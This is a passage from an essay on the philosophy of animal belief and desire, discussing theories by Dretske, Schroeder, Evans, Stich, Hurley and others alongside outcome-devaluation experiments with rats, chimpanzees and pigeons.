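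A desire can also keep an animal directed at one goal through a long series of different acts. Hilbert, in *Content, intention, and explanation*, argues that even if Dretske's theory can explain single pieces of behavior, it has trouble with extended sequences. Some sequences are linked by chaining, in which the animal's structure fits that of its surroundings. Suppose a rat has to pull a cord to turn on the light, and then press the lever. Pulling the cord produces the cue for pressing, so the rat can complete the sequence without any state that keeps it directed at food.

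Hilbert argues that chaining cannot explain every coherent sequence of acts. Some acts make sense only on the assumption that the agent will reach the goal. If Fred invites friends over for a beer on Saturday before he has bought any, the invitation doesn't help him get it. It makes sense because he intends to have some by then. If the shop is closed, he will try another one, and if he can't get beer anywhere, he will call his friends. The rat's hunger may last as long as Fred's plan does, but hunger that only switches learned links on and off would not guide the rat's behavior when a link in the chain was broken.

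### Desire as the driver of learning

Timothy Schroeder, who wrote his dissertation under Dretske, developed the account into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He later defended it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A rat wants food if it can represent food and is organized so that these representations help produce a learning signal when they occur.

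Dretske's version required only that food strengthen the rat's behavior. Schroeder improves on this by requiring that the rat also represent the food. He holds that desires draw on the same representational abilities as perceptions and beliefs, so a creature can want anything it can believe. The theory can also allow for a desire that a committee decide in one's favor, since news of the decision could produce a learning signal regardless of what one had done.

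The learning signal compares how much reward the animal is receiving, *r*, with how much it expected, *e*:

signal = *r* − *e*

Suppose a pellet is worth 5 to a rat. If the rat expects nothing and gets a pellet, the signal is +5, and the rat becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Once it has learned to expect the pellet, *r* and *e* are both 5, so the signal is zero and the rat learns nothing more. If the dispenser then jams, the signal is −5 and the rat becomes less likely to press. A signal lasts only a moment, whereas a person can want something for years, even while asleep. Schroeder therefore identifies the desire with the lasting organization that makes such signals possible. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, which is there even when it is off.

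Schroeder's main argument starts from the premise that desire is a natural kind, a category whose real nature science has to discover, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Everyone knows that desires typically move people to act, lead to pleasure when things go well, and direct attention. Schroeder argues that all these effects have a single cause, the brain's reward system, which releases the chemical dopamine, and that the output of this system is a learning signal. He concludes that desire is what drives reward-based learning, and that action and pleasure are only its usual effects.

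Carolyn Morillo had used the same method and concluded that the activity of the reward system is pleasure itself. The evidence favors Schroeder on this point, since rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the system. The reward system's link with action is also well supported. Richard Holton, reviewing the later book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, lose their motivation to act. Rats genetically engineered to lack a working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds them artificially or stimulates them with caffeine.

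But Holton argues that this shows less than Arpaly and Schroeder need. Perhaps every desire has to go through the dopamine system to affect behavior, but some desires start elsewhere, such as in judgments about what would be best.

Leonard Katz, reviewing *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to an earlier step in the argument. Schroeder reasons that a reward is something one desires, so the theory of reinforcement, which reveals what rewards are, also reveals what desires are. Katz replies that "reward" has two meanings here. In ordinary speech a reward is something a person deserves or has consciously worked for, while in psychology it is anything that reinforces behavior. Katz adds that dopamine also signals novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 percent of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant events such as pain, so the signal may not be about desire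 alone.

### A creature that cannot move or feel

If action and pleasure are only usual effects of desire, there could be desires without either. On Schroeder's theory, a creature that can represent the weather and learn in the right way could want sunny days even if, by its nature, it can neither move nor feel anything. It would never do anything to bring a sunny day about, and it would be neither pleased by sunshine nor sorry about clouds.

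Many people find this outlandish. They object that what we already know about desire ties it to action and feeling, and that nobody learns what a desire is by learning about reinforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Bratman's "Dretske's Desires," from the 1990 symposium, as one source for criticisms of this kind.

Schroeder can reply that this is how natural kinds work. People first identified water as something clear and drinkable, but muddy water and ice are still water. If desire is a natural kind, some unusual desires could lack the features by which we first recognized desire.

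This reply is weaker than it looks. Once chemists found out what water is made of, people readily used the word "water" for whatever had that composition. It is less clear that we should use "desire" for whatever has a particular learning mechanism. A person who could no longer learn from reward might still make plans, look forward to things and be sad when they fell through. Most of us would say that this person had desires and that the motionless weather-watcher did not. Neuroscientists can find out which mechanism produces these effects in mammals, but we might still care more about the effects. Whether desire depends on the mechanism or the effects matters in practice for neural networks whose weights no longer change after training.

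According to Katz, Schroeder counts the desire for food as instrumental because it comes and goes with appetite, whereas he thinks intrinsic desires are stable. On this view, the rat wants food only as a means to homeostasis, which means keeping its blood sugar, salt and so on at steady levels. The dissertation *Dretske and Socrates* (1990) similarly suggests that Dretske's theory could become a parallel to Socrates's doctrine that all desire is for the good, with homeostasis in place of the good.

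Katz thinks it's a stretch to say that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means to homeostasis. An instrumental desire also normally depends on a belief about means, and neither the child nor the rat has beliefs about blood sugar. But it is hard to say exactly what the rat wants. Each pellet brings a taste, a fuller stomach and a rise in blood sugar, just as each monarch had both a look and a flavor for the bird. An experimenter could partly separate these effects, for instance by offering pellets that taste good but have no food value.

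### Addicts and expected reward

Pober agrees with Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Schroeder and Arpaly picked the wrong states. They connect desire with the reward an animal receives, while Pober connects it with the reward the animal expects.

The argument is partly about timing, because wanting something leads a person to try to get it, so the wanting has to come first. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys could earn apple juice by pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. Early in training, their dopamine neurons became more active when the juice arrived. Later the same neurons responded to the light instead of the juice, which the monkeys now expected. The rise in expected reward came early enough to help produce the press.

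The change also gives more natural results. Marge expected nothing good from frog legs, so she didn't want them until she had tried them. Pober's other character, Homer, remembers loving a certain candy bar as a child. As an adult he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it is far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that he hadn't really wanted it, while Pober can say that he wanted it very much and was disappointed. The reward system computes this expectation, which may differ from what a person consciously believes.

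The disagreement matters for ethics in cases of addiction. Addictive drugs flood the brain with dopamine, so the reward system keeps overestimating how rewarding the drug will be. Because Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with received reward, they can say that addicts are drawn to the drug more strongly than they desire it. This would help explain why people partly excuse addicts. Leaving small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine is terrible, but most people would think even worse of someone who did it to watch a football match.

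If Pober is right, this explanation fails, because the exaggerated expectation is itself the desire. Holton also rejects the explanation, arguing that a craving is just what a strong, unsatisfied desire is like. Both seem right that addicts desire the drug, since a person who gives up a job and a family for it wants it badly, however little they enjoy it. There may be other reasons to excuse addicts.

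On Pober's theory, the trained rat also has a current desire. When the light comes on, the rat's expected reward rises before it presses the lever. But the amount of expected reward does not by itself identify the reward, since juice and grapes might be worth the same to a monkey. Pober therefore requires the brain to associate the cue with the particular thing the animal wants.

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this kind of theory and rejected it because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober answers that the two states differ in what people should do with them. Someone who believes it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow should give up the belief on waking to gray skies, whereas someone who wants it to be sunny should use a weather-controlling machine if they have one. This is a good answer, but it brings back part of the action-based theory, since whether a state is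 a desire now depends partly on what the agent should do about it.

### Desires and goals

Carruthers agrees that desires can be correct or incorrect but explains them through pleasure. When people consider doing something, they imagine it and its likely results, and parts of the brain that assess value respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. To desire an outcome is to represent it with this pleasure built in. The pleasure represents how good the outcome is for the creature in biological terms, and it can misrepresent this. Carruthers calls such states affective desires, and he thinks many philosophers confuse them with goals. Affective desires contribute to a decision, which results in an intention to act. The world has to be changed to match the intention, not the affective desire.

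This division explains the cases that caused trouble for Dretske. Imagining frog legs disgusts Marge, so she doesn't want them. People can want things they have never had, and can wish that the past had been different, because they can imagine these things with pleasure. Fred's preparations for Saturday can fit together because he has formed an intention, which he can keep even when the thought of beer doesn't appeal to him.

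Receptivity to reward determines which outcomes will strengthen an animal's behavior, but the animal need not represent any of those outcomes before it acts, or keep one as a goal. Carruthers's account would apply to the rat only if the rat represented the food, and found the prospect pleasant, before it pressed the lever. Psychologists can test for such a representation by making the food worthless to the rat after training and seeing whether it still presses the lever.

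## A rat and a person who both avoid poison

If a new food makes a rat ill, the rat will usually refuse that food from then on. A person who learned that the food was poisonous would refuse it too. Evans (1981) argued in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* that the rat and the person don't have the same belief, even though they both avoid the food. He was asking whether people who speak a language believe its rules, and he used the rat to explain what a belief is.

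Evans pointed out that the rat shows its supposed belief in only one way, by not eating. The person could also stop a friend from eating the food, or give it to an enemy. Someone who thought that small doses would make them immune might even eat a little every day. Evans concluded that the rat just has a disposition to avoid a certain food, because a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects," and its effect on any project must depend on what else the believer thinks.

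Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, agrees that calling the rat's state a belief adds nothing to saying that the food once made the rat ill and that the rat now avoids it. But Wright also describes a rat that might count as having a belief. It moves some of the food to the place where an aggressor usually feeds, keeps its children from eating it, and slips some into an experimenter's tea. Recruitment alone could not explain this behavior, because illness after eating can give an indicator control over eating but can't train a rat to carry food to an enemy.

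Perhaps the ordinary rat does have a belief and only lacks friends and enemies to use it on. A castaway alone on an island would also do nothing with a poisonous berry except avoid it, but could warn anyone else who came ashore. Evans's demand must therefore be about what a state could do, not how many things it has done. The philosopher John Campbell raised the harder case of knowing the plot of *Bleak House*, which seems useful for very little. Wright answers that people who know something explicitly can tell the truth about it, lie, keep quiet or be sarcastic, depending on what they want.

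### Information that cannot join in reasoning

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) argues that the same contrast exists within the human mind. Subdoxastic states carry information and help to produce beliefs, but are not beliefs themselves. Suppose English speakers store rules of grammar in their heads that help them judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Now suppose a speaker comes to believe that if a certain rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Even if the speaker's brain stores that rule, the speaker won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, whereas a linguist who believed the rule probably would.

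Stich's other examples include depth perception. In experiments by Bela Julesz, viewers saw the same random pattern of dots with each eye, except that one section was shifted sideways in one eye's copy. That section appeared to be in front of or behind the rest. The viewers' visual systems must have measured the shift, but the viewers knew only that some dots looked nearer than others.

Stich gives two reasons why such states aren't beliefs. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. The first reason doesn't help with rats, because they can't report anything, but the second applies to them directly. The bait-shy rat's information about a food, like the speaker's information about grammar, has a very narrow range of effects.

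Stich allows that subdoxastic states may take part in inference. For example, a process much like reasoning may lead from the shift between the two patterns to the belief that some dots are nearer. He also doesn't think that people draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. So having the right inferential role depends on how widely a state connects with others, and many states could fall between the stored rule and the linguist's belief.

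### Thoughts with parts

Evans thought that beliefs must have parts because of the role they play in inference. Someone who infers that a poisonous mushroom would harm a child can make the same inference about a poisonous berry. It would be strange if these abilities were unrelated, because a principle of reasoning never applies to just one set of statements. Both inferences must draw on some general ability, which we usually call having the concept of poison.

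This led Evans to what philosophers call the generality constraint. We should not say that someone believes that *a* is *F* unless they can also entertain the thought that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* they can think about. For example, we should not explain a creature's behavior by saying it believes it is in pain unless it can also entertain the thought that someone else is in pain.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a similar feature of thought, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They also held that anyone who can infer *P* from "*P* and *Q*" can infer *Q* from it. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) notes that systematicity and the generality constraint are equivalent in at least some forms. But Fodor and Pylyshyn presented systematicity as a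 fact about minds that a theory should explain, while Evans's constraint is a requirement that a creature must meet before we credit it with a thought at all.

Evans's demand may be too strong, and *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker version. Even a weak version would be hard for the bait-shy rat to meet. The rat can learn to avoid a second food, but if it has to fall ill again to do so, it has only acquired a second link. To recombine what it knows, it would have to apply what it learned from one food to another, or use what it knows about the first food in a new way.

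### Ten cues and ten aims

A simple calculation brings out the practical advantage of recombination. Suppose an animal can recognize ten foods by smell, and each is good or bad for something different. One is poisonous, for instance, and another keeps well through the winter. The animal also has ten aims, such as feeding its young or getting rid of a rival, and what it should do with a food depends on which aim it has at the time. If it has only an indicator-response mapping, it needs a separate link for each pairing of a smell with an aim:

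10 × 10 = 100 links

If it has beliefs and desires, it needs a belief state for each food, a desire state for each aim, and one rule for combining them, which is to do whatever it thinks will bring about what it wants:

10 + 10 + 1 = 21 parts

An eleventh food would add ten links to the mapping but only one belief. With a hundred foods and a hundred aims, the totals would be 10,000 and 201.

The advantage disappears when the numbers are small. An animal with two foods and two aims needs either four links or five parts (two beliefs, two desires and the rule). If it has only one aim, the mapping is always smaller. Ten foods, for example, require ten links, compared with ten beliefs, one desire and the rule. The rat, as Evans describes it, only protects itself from the bad food, so it is roughly in this situation, and a belief would be a more complicated way to achieve the same thing.

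The calculation also slightly overstates the advantage of the belief-desire system. The rule works only if the animal knows what its actions will bring about, so it needs means-end beliefs as well. If it had to learn a separate one for every pairing of a food with an aim, it would need a hundred of them and would save nothing. It saves something only if these beliefs are general, such as the belief that whatever eats poison falls ill, which would help an animal protect itself, protect its young and harm a rival.

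So an animal with many aims and general means-end beliefs would benefit from having separate beliefs and desires. This doesn't tell us whether any given animal has them. Its brain may have plenty of room for a hundred links, or it may need only a dozen of them. Once an animal has learned all hundred links, it will behave just like an animal with the twenty-one parts.

Evans faced the same problem with language. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. A theory of what the sentences mean could have a hundred axioms, one for each sentence, or twenty-one, one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a speaker who understands the whole language fits either one.

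Evans proposed to decide between them by looking at how people learn and forget. Suppose someone understands all twenty-five sentences made from five of the names and five of the predicates. They then hear a sixth name in two sentences, in circumstances that make the meaning clear. If they can now understand the three sentences that combine the new name with the other predicates, they very probably don't learn each sentence separately. Similarly, if they forget what a name means, they should simultaneously stop understanding every sentence that contains it.

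An experimenter could adapt both tests for animals. In the first, an animal would learn how a new food affects two of its aims, and the experimenter would then see whether it used the food correctly when it had a third aim. In the second, an animal that had been giving a bad food to its rivals would eat some and discover that it was now harmless. If everything the animal did with the food depended on a single state, it should also stop giving the food to its rivals.

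Wright doubts that results like these would show as much as Evans hoped. They might show that one brain state underlies a speaker's grasp of every sentence containing a certain name. But we could accept that and still keep the list of a hundred sentences, without adding a theory of what the names mean. Similarly, one part of an animal's brain might affect everything it does with a food without representing the food as poisonous.

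Evans did not think that a speaker who passed his tests would *believe* the twenty-one axioms. The states behind the speaker's ability have the right structure, but they serve only one project, which is using the language. So recombination is not enough for belief, and the resulting states must also have a wide inferential role. The animal version of the test is more demanding because the animal has to combine its information about the food with a new aim. An animal that passed would be using the same information for several projects, which Evans said the rat couldn't do.

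### Many cues or many responses

Under the test Bennett (1990) proposes in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, we should explain an animal's behavior by a belief that *P* only if the situations in which the behavior occurs share a feature that involves *P* and share no simpler feature. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, the chemical is enough to explain this behavior. An animal passes the test if the situations in which it looks for food have nothing in common except that each contains evidence of food.

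The rule has to allow for mistakes, since an animal may look for food where there isn't any. Bennett therefore includes situations that seem to the animal like ones where it could get food, whether or not they seem similar to us. Bennett notes that the only common feature we see in a set of situations might be that another animal is frightened, while the animal we are studying detects the same smell in all of them.

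Under Bennett's rule, if the rat refuses food only when it detects a certain smell, we should explain the refusal by the smell. If it refuses food in response to many kinds of evidence whose only common feature is that they indicate poison, Bennett would let us say that it believes the food is poisonous, even if refusing to eat is the only thing it ever does about it. Similarly, if an animal gives the same warning call in response to many different signs of a predator, Bennett takes this as good evidence that it thinks a predator is near.

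Evans would not accept this rat as a believer, because its state would still serve only one project. Bennett argues that variety in the cues is what matters. If an animal received the same stimulus each time but still ran, climbed or dug as the situation required, that would be magic, because it would have no way of knowing which to do. This shows that appropriately varied responses require varied cues, but not that varied cues are enough. A fire alarm with sensors for smoke, heat and carbon monoxide responds to several kinds of evidence of fire, but only by ringing.

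The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives each kind of variety its own place in his account of how belief evolved. The account comes from his book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), and Spurrett explains it in *The Natural History of Desire*. It begins with detection systems, which link one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when hair cells on its head detect a gust of air, which might come from a toad about to strike. Such systems take few resources, but other animals can exploit them. Some predators attract fireflies by copying the flashes the fireflies use to find mates.

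One improvement is to track the same thing through several cues. A reed warbler judges whether an egg is its own or a cuckoo's by the egg's size, color and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Sterelny calls this robust tracking. The other improvement is response breadth, the ability to respond to the same thing in different ways. An animal that notices a predator might run away, approach it, or carry on while watching it more closely, perhaps depending on its own condition. Sterelny counts a state as belief-like when it has both features. He calls it a decoupled representation because it tracks something in the world but its function isn't to control any particular behavior.

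In these terms, Bennett's rule is mainly a test for robust tracking, while Evans's complaint about the rat is that it lacks response breadth. The bird that avoids monarch butterflies seems to lack both, since it responds only to one appearance, and always in the same way. The reed warbler has robust tracking, but if it uses the information only to reject eggs, it is more like the fire alarm than the person who knows about the poison.

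Sterelny is more doubtful about desires. Other animals may gain by deceiving an animal about its surroundings, but its own organs gain nothing by deceiving it about its needs. Simple drives such as thirst, in a fixed order of priority, can therefore guide much of its behaviour. Sterelny thinks that even people have probably not moved completely from drives to full preferences. Spurrett objects that signals from inside the body are not always clear, and that an animal with several possible responses has to compare their value. If Sterelny is right, an animal could have states much like beliefs while its drives were no more like desires than the lever-pressing rat's hunger is.

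### Reasons without reasoning

Dretske (2006), in *Minimal rationality*, defends the idea that an animal can act for a reason without reasoning, so all of this may ask less of animals than it seems to. People certainly act this way. A driver who brakes at a red light has a reason to brake but rarely works out that braking would be a good idea.

This is an effective reply to anyone who thinks that acting for a reason requires reflection. *Two kinds of purposive action*, for example, reserves the phrase for agents who are aware of their reasons as reasons, where this awareness partly causes them to act. By that standard, many drivers might often not be acting for a reason when they stop at a red light. Evans instead required that the belief be available for other uses. He accepted that someone who knows about a poison might not use it on an enemy because the idea never occurred to them. The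 driver doesn't have to reason either, as long as they could use the belief that the light is red in other ways, such as mentioning it to a passenger or inferring that the cars on the other road are about to move.

As Evans describes it, the bait-shy rat's state has no use beyond making the rat avoid the food. On Dretske's theory, recruitment can still give the rat a reason to refuse the food. But Dretske's reply defends the claim that the rat has a belief only by lowering the standard for belief.

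Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, requires more than Dretske does. On her view, an animal acts for its own reasons only if it can combine the same end with different means, and the same means with different ends. It must also be able to make mistakes, so that choosing the wrong means to one end differs from choosing the right means to another. But it needn't be able to use its information everywhere. Its reasoning may be limited to what Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality," outside which it can't reason in the same way at all.

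Hurley imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, infers that A is dominant over C, and uses this in pursuing various goals. But when one tree has more fruit than a second, and the second has more than a third, the monkey can't infer that the first has more than the third. Hurley claims only that such an animal is possible.

A chimpanzee called Sheba may be a real example. In Sarah Boysen's experiments, Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of candy. Another chimpanzee got the candy in that dish, and Sheba got the candy in the other. She kept pointing to the larger amount. Sheba had already learned the numerals from 1 to 4, and when Boysen replaced the candy with numerals, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the candy, Sheba chose the larger amount again.

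Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that the sight of candy did not. But Sheba may have known all along which dish to choose and been unable to stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile, in which case her knowledge wasn't confined to numerals. A later experiment paired a dish of candy with a numeral, which should have made the candy especially hard to resist. Three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they did with two numerals. Hurley takes this as some support for her interpretation but admits that the two explanations are hard to separate.

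People, too, can reason well in one context and badly in another. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which ones they would have to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but 90 to 95 percent of people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task is to look for cheats. Hurley replies that people have the general ability but sometimes fail to use it, and that their language is evidence of the ability. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* draws a different lesson from such imperfections, arguing that the states people can put into words are less sophisticated than philosophers suppose and nonverbal states are more sophisticated, which makes both equally good candidates for belief.

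This makes it unreasonable to demand that a belief be available for every possible inference, but it doesn't follow that a state with only one use is a belief. Hurley's monkey can use what it knows about A and C for several ends, so within its island it has the flexibility that the bait-shy rat lacks in every domain. Three cues and three aims would be enough for the monkey to benefit, since it would need seven parts, while a mapping from each cue to each aim would need nine links.

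Hurley therefore relaxes Evans's standard but keeps what made it plausible. She doesn't claim that the monkey has beliefs in the full sense, and she applies her conditions mainly to perceptions and intentions. She also thinks that whether we say such an animal has rudimentary concepts or none is only a choice of terminology. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, went further and called the whole question moot, because it is about whether our concept of belief properly applies to animals, not about what animals are like. That may be true of the monkey, but we still have to find out whether the rat can use what it has learned about a food for more than one purpose.

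## Rats whose food is made worthless and a pigeon that pecks away its meals

Evans thought that a rat made ill by a food shows what it has learned in only one way, by not eating the food. In the same year, Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* that rats with an aversion to a food also press less on a lever that used to deliver it.

Psychologists call the method outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes a reward worthless after training, then checks whether the animal stops performing the trained action before the action has brought it the devalued reward.

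### Pressing for a food that has gone bad

Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) explains how the aversion came about. The rats ate sucrose pellets, an injection of lithium chloride made them ill, and after several such pairings they ate less of the pellets.

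Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing now produced no food. The rats that had turned against the earned food pressed less than those that had turned against the free food. The two foods had come on separate days in this experiment, but a second experiment that alternated them within each session had the same result. Both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

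It was important that the lever delivered no food in the final test, because bad food could have punished each press and reduced pressing through further ordinary training. Without food, the rats could rely only on what they had already learned. They had learned to press before the food went bad, and they weren't pressing for it when they learned that it was bad.

A rat will press less under these conditions only if it has stored the information that pressing brings this particular food and its attitude to the food has changed since training. The stored information is a means-end belief, or something close to one. The rat would go on pressing if it hated the pellets but had no record of what the lever delivers, or if it knew what the lever delivers but still liked the pellets.

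If a rat had only the link that Dretske described, it would go on pressing too, because the link contains nothing about food. Edward Thorndike, who timed cats as they learned to escape from puzzle boxes, thought that animals learn only such links from reward. Blaisdell (2017) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* that, for Thorndike, consequences strengthen or weaken the link between a situation and a movement without becoming part of what the animal learns. The Cambridge rats had evidently learned more than a link of this kind.

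Blaisdell finds a later experiment by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla even more convincing. In 1985 they trained each rat to press a lever and to pull a chain, rewarding one action with sugar solution and the other with food pellets. They then made one of the rewards aversive. The rats did less of the action that had earned that reward but kept doing the other, so they hadn't simply become less willing to work.

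Rats also work less for food that is still good if they have just had enough of it, as Fred would stay out of the kitchen if he had already had four beers. In another experiment, Balleine and Dickinson let rats earn a salty solution from one lever and a lemon-flavored one from another. After an hour with free access to one of the solutions, the rats pressed less on the lever that had produced it, although the two movements were nearly identical and neither lever was now producing anything.

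### When pressing is a habit

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it stops when its outcome loses its value, and a habit if it continues. Blaisdell's example of a human habit is going to sit where an easy chair used to be after someone has moved it. In a 1908 study, rats that knew a maze well ran into the end wall when the experimenters shortened the alley.

In *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (2008), Shea, Krug and Tobler say that the habit system chooses actions by cached values, which are stored numbers for how good each action has proved. The system keeps little or no record of what made an action good. When a food goes bad, nothing connects the food to the number for pressing the lever, so the number stays high until the rat has pressed several times and got the bad food.

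Long training is supposed to turn goal-directed actions into habits, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies it did not. In 1982 Adams did report such a change, finding that rats pressed less for a spoiled food if they had earned it 100 times, but not if they had earned it 500 times. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, however, rats that worked for alcohol still pressed less after drinking some beforehand, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Some became less sensitive to devaluation over that time, but others became more sensitive. Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days and found the two groups equally goal-directed overall, although devaluation affected the timing of their sequences differently.

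*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* even reports the reverse of the expected order, with rats sensitive to devaluation after 16 sessions but not after two or eight. Cues also matter. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the box, and the rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but lost this sensitivity within a few more. Researchers have mostly failed to produce habits in people by training them for longer. A rat may press from habit after six sessions or for the reward after a hundred, so we can't tell which it is doing from the amount of training.

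Habits do exist, though. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers went with which cue. The experimenters then gave some of them an aversion to the food, but these rats still chose the right lever for each cue and pressed it as much as the others did, until pressing it produced food again. These rats fit Dretske's account very well. Through learning, indicators of the cues had come to control what they did, and they kept working for food they no longer liked.

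A rat can therefore press a lever in either of two ways, which look the same until someone makes the food worthless. Whether the rat is acting on beliefs and desires may differ from one lever press to the next, so it isn't very useful to ask the question about rats in general.

### The pigeon

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate their 1990 requirement that we explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action depends on a means-end belief and a desire that interact rationally. This requires two kinds of test. One changes the value of the outcome, as Adams and Dickinson did. The other changes whether the action produces the outcome, for instance by giving the food for free, so that an animal that presses only to get food no longer has a reason to press.

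An animal can pass one test and fail the other. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* describes rats with damage to the insular cortex, a part of the brain involved in taste. They still responded to a change in whether their actions brought food, but not to a change in the food's value. This is some evidence that the rats' information about the lever and their attitude to the food are separate states, as the belief-desire model requires.

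Heyes and Dickinson illustrate failure with a single pigeon. Food had always followed a small visual signal, and the pigeon pecked at the signal, as pigeons do, although pecking did nothing to bring the food. The experimenters then introduced an omission schedule, in which food followed the signal only if the pigeon didn't peck at it. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial, so no food came. After enough of these trials, the signal no longer predicted food, and the pigeon lost interest and stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, which made the signal attractive again, so the pigeon went back to pecking and the food stopped.

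The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, though it would have eaten on all 40 if it had ignored the signal. Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles can often go on indefinitely.

On Dretske's account, the pigeon seems to have a belief, since it has an internal state that indicates the signal and has come to control pecking because the signal went with food. This is classical conditioning, but Lockery and Stich argued that the account covers that too. The belief might be true, because food does follow the signal whenever the pigeon has stopped pecking. The pigeon is also receptive to food, which is why the signal attracts it. But this receptivity only attaches pecking to the signal, and pecking then deprives it of the food. If we say that the pigeon pecks because it wants food, we also have to say what it believes pecking will do, and it is hard to find a belief that fits.

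The most obvious belief to attribute to the pigeon is a false one, that pecking brings food. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested something similar about chicks in an experiment by Wayne Hershberger. The chicks kept approaching a food bowl even though moving away from it would have worked better. They still got the food about 30 percent of the time, and Allen and Bekoff thought this might be enough to maintain a belief that approaching works.

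Heyes and Dickinson reply that this can't explain the cycles. The pigeon starts pecking again after a series of trials in which it held back and got food. Those trials are evidence that holding back works, so an animal acting on a belief about how to get food should hold back more. This is a good reply. Occasional success might explain why an animal persists with a poor method, but here success with the better method leads the pigeon to return to the worse one.

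Allen and Bekoff also pointed out that a belief or desire can cause behavior without any practical inference. For example, a tennis player may double-fault because the thought of it makes him nervous. Likewise, the pigeon might believe that food is coming and peck out of something like excitement. Heyes and Dickinson allow that this may happen but ask how anyone could tell such pecking from pecking not caused by a belief. Their evidence is about pecking, so they don't need to show that the pigeon has no beliefs at all. Similarly, Sheba the chimpanzee may have known which dish to choose even as she pointed at the wrong one.

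### Tests that suit the animal

Grain in a field doesn't disappear because a pigeon has pecked at something nearby. Allen and Bekoff complained that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. They said a predator's search image of its prey and a bee's cognitive map might count as mental states even if the behavior they produce fails the tests.

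Heyes and Dickinson draw the opposite lesson from evolution. If evolution has fitted an animal's behavior to its normal surroundings, the behavior will look rational there whether or not the animal does any reasoning. A pigeon that pecks at whatever comes before food will usually get fed. We can find out why it pecks only by putting it somewhere unusual, where pecking is a mistake. They also worry that explanations in terms of belief and desire are too hard to give up. Unless someone can say when such explanations are wrong, people can give them for sunflowers that turn toward the light or a mimosa that folds its leaves when touched.

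Allen (2001) argues in *Intentionality* that scientists shouldn't settle what counts as a mental state before doing the experiments. Early chemists had to pick out samples of gold by color, hardness and density, but they would have been wrong to *define* gold by these properties before comparing many samples. Allen suggests that comparing many species and machines may similarly change our idea of what it is for a state to be about something.

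We can accept this sensible advice and still use the two tests, if we treat them as chemists treated density. Heyes and Dickinson describe their criteria as valuable in practice but not logically decisive. A mapping from cues to responses can't explain what an animal does when it passes both tests, but an animal may fail for a reason the experimenter hasn't thought of.

### Sugar water for a thirsty rat

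Allen and Bekoff's most general objection was that nobody can test for a belief on its own. If an animal doesn't do what we predicted, we can always keep attributing the belief to it and change our minds about what else it believes or wants. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example of how a reasonable experimenter could go wrong.

Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that shifting rats from hunger to thirst changes what they will work for, if they have already consumed the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. Without this experience, rats that learned to work for sugar water while hungry behave the same when thirsty, even though thirst should change how much they want it. An experimenter who saw only this second result might conclude that desire has nothing to do with their behavior.

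The same thing happens with hunger. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment by Balleine (1992) in which rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for a new food. When these rats were later made hungry, they pressed no more than rats that weren't. Rats that had already eaten the food while hungry did adjust their pressing to its new value. Psychologists call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns how much an outcome is worth to it in a certain condition by consuming it in that condition.

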